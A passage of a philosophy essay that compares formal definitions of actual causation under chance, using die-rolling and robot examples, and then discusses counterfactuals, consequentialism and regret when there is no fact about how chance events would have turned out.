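An action can "certainly cause" an effect without "settling" it. The robot could have made the first move and stayed safe throughout, so the move didn't guarantee the effect. Similarly, if we learn that the gambler rolled and won, her roll certainly caused the win, even though it had only a 1/6 chance of winning. Khan and colleagues also use expressions for what holds after all executions of an action and what holds after some. We can use these to define settling a fact and opening a possibility, but not shifting a chance, because the executions have no weights.

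Without weights, "possibly" can mean anything from barely possible to almost certain. Suppose somebody rolls a fair die twice and we learn that at least one six came up. Each roll possibly caused this, but neither certainly did. Of the 36 equally likely pairs, 11 contain a six. The first six came from the first roll in six of those pairs and from the second roll in the other five, so the first roll is the cause with probability 6/11.

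The swap is more troublesome because whether it counts as a cause depends on how we describe the roll. Suppose the gambler swaps in the loaded die, rolls it and gets a six. If we describe the roll as "roll the die on the table", a roll that lands on six was already possible before the swap. The swap is then not even a possible cause, although it tripled the chance of a six. If we describe the roll as "roll the loaded die", the swap made this action possible and so certainly caused the six. The answer varies with the description because the definitions ignore the change in the chance of a six.

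Unlike Khan and colleagues, Liu and Belle ask in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025) what would have happened without the action, though only for actions with a single result. They remove an initial part of the sequence of actions, keep the later actions that are still possible, and check whether the effect still occurs. They define the cause as the shortest initial part after which the effect holds permanently and without which it would not have occurred.

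Suppose a robot picks up a fragile object C, drops it, and picks up another object, D. Under Liu and Belle's definition, the first two actions together are the cause of C being broken. But if the robot picks up C and then D, both actions together are the cause of it holding at least one object, because either would have been enough without the other. Many people would say that picking up C was the cause, as it came first. Liu and Belle acknowledge that their definition ignores which of two competing causes took effect first.

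In a third, odder example, the robot picks up C, drops it, picks up D, cools D until it is brittle, and drops that too. The cause of at least one object being broken is picking up C, dropping it and picking up D. Picking up D broke nothing, but it is part of the cause because the robot would still break D if we removed only the first two actions, and it can't break D without picking it up.

Their causes also include any irrelevant actions that came earlier. If we treat the environment's reactions as known and apply the definition to the robot that became vulnerable at location 2, the cause includes the message, which Khan and colleagues rule out. If the gambler ordered a drink before rolling a six, ordering the drink would be part of the cause of her win. We might try to fix this by removing one action at a time, but for the swap we would then have to know what the fair die would have shown.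 From the chances alone, we can infer only that it would have missed the six with a probability between 2/3 and 1.

### Regret without a fact to regret

The lack of a pairing also matters in ethics, since people often judge an action by comparing it with what would have happened otherwise. Hájek (2024) points out in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* that an action nobody performs has no consequences, so a theory that tells us to choose the action with the best consequences has to rely on counterfactuals. Pruss (2008) argues in *Consequentialism and counterfactuals* that the theory cannot work if there are no facts about how chance events would have turned out, because its standard version says an action is right if no alternative "would in fact" have had better consequences.

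Philosophers often distinguish what a person ought to do given her evidence from what she ought to do given the facts. If a respectable doctor unknowingly gives you poisonous pills, you ought to take them given your evidence, but throw them away given the facts. In *Obligation and Regret When There is No Fact of the Matter*, Hare (2011) distinguishes two things the second sense could mean, which are what a fully informed and benevolent observer would want you to do and what there is most reason to do. Hare argues that these can differ when there is no fact about what would have happened if you had acted differently.

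The die game suggests how this might happen. Suppose the gambler rolls a two. An observer who knows everything, including how the die lands, would prefer her to decline and keep her money. But rolling was worth 7/6 on average, and nothing at the time determined that she would lose. If the reasons for an action depend on what it might bring about, she had most reason to roll.

The observer's advice also changes with what she does, so it can't help her choose. If she declines, no face comes up, and the observer knows only the chances, which favour rolling, so the observer would want her to roll. If she rolls and loses, the observer would want her to decline.

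One reply is that the observer has an unfair advantage, since knowing that the die will land on two means knowing the future, as the seer did. Perhaps no sense of "ought" should depend on such knowledge, though Rabinowicz's utilitarian would disagree.

Another reply is that there is a fact about how an unrolled die would have landed. The observer would know it, and there would be most reason to do whatever would turn out best, so the two senses would match again. Khoo (2021), in *No fact of the middle*, argues that there are no such facts. If there were, we could never discover them, so we would often not know whether regret was fitting, but in some of those cases we clearly do know.

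Suppose the casino had offered the gambler a free roll, paying 12 for a six and nothing otherwise, and she had refused out of laziness. It seems obvious that she has something to regret. But if a hidden fact determined that the die would have landed on two, she lost nothing by refusing, and she can't rule this out. A believer in hidden facts could answer that she should regret giving up the chance, whatever the die would have shown. That seems right, but then the hidden fact doesn't help explain her regret. She gave up a 1/6 chance of winning 12, and she can know that without knowing how the die would have landed.
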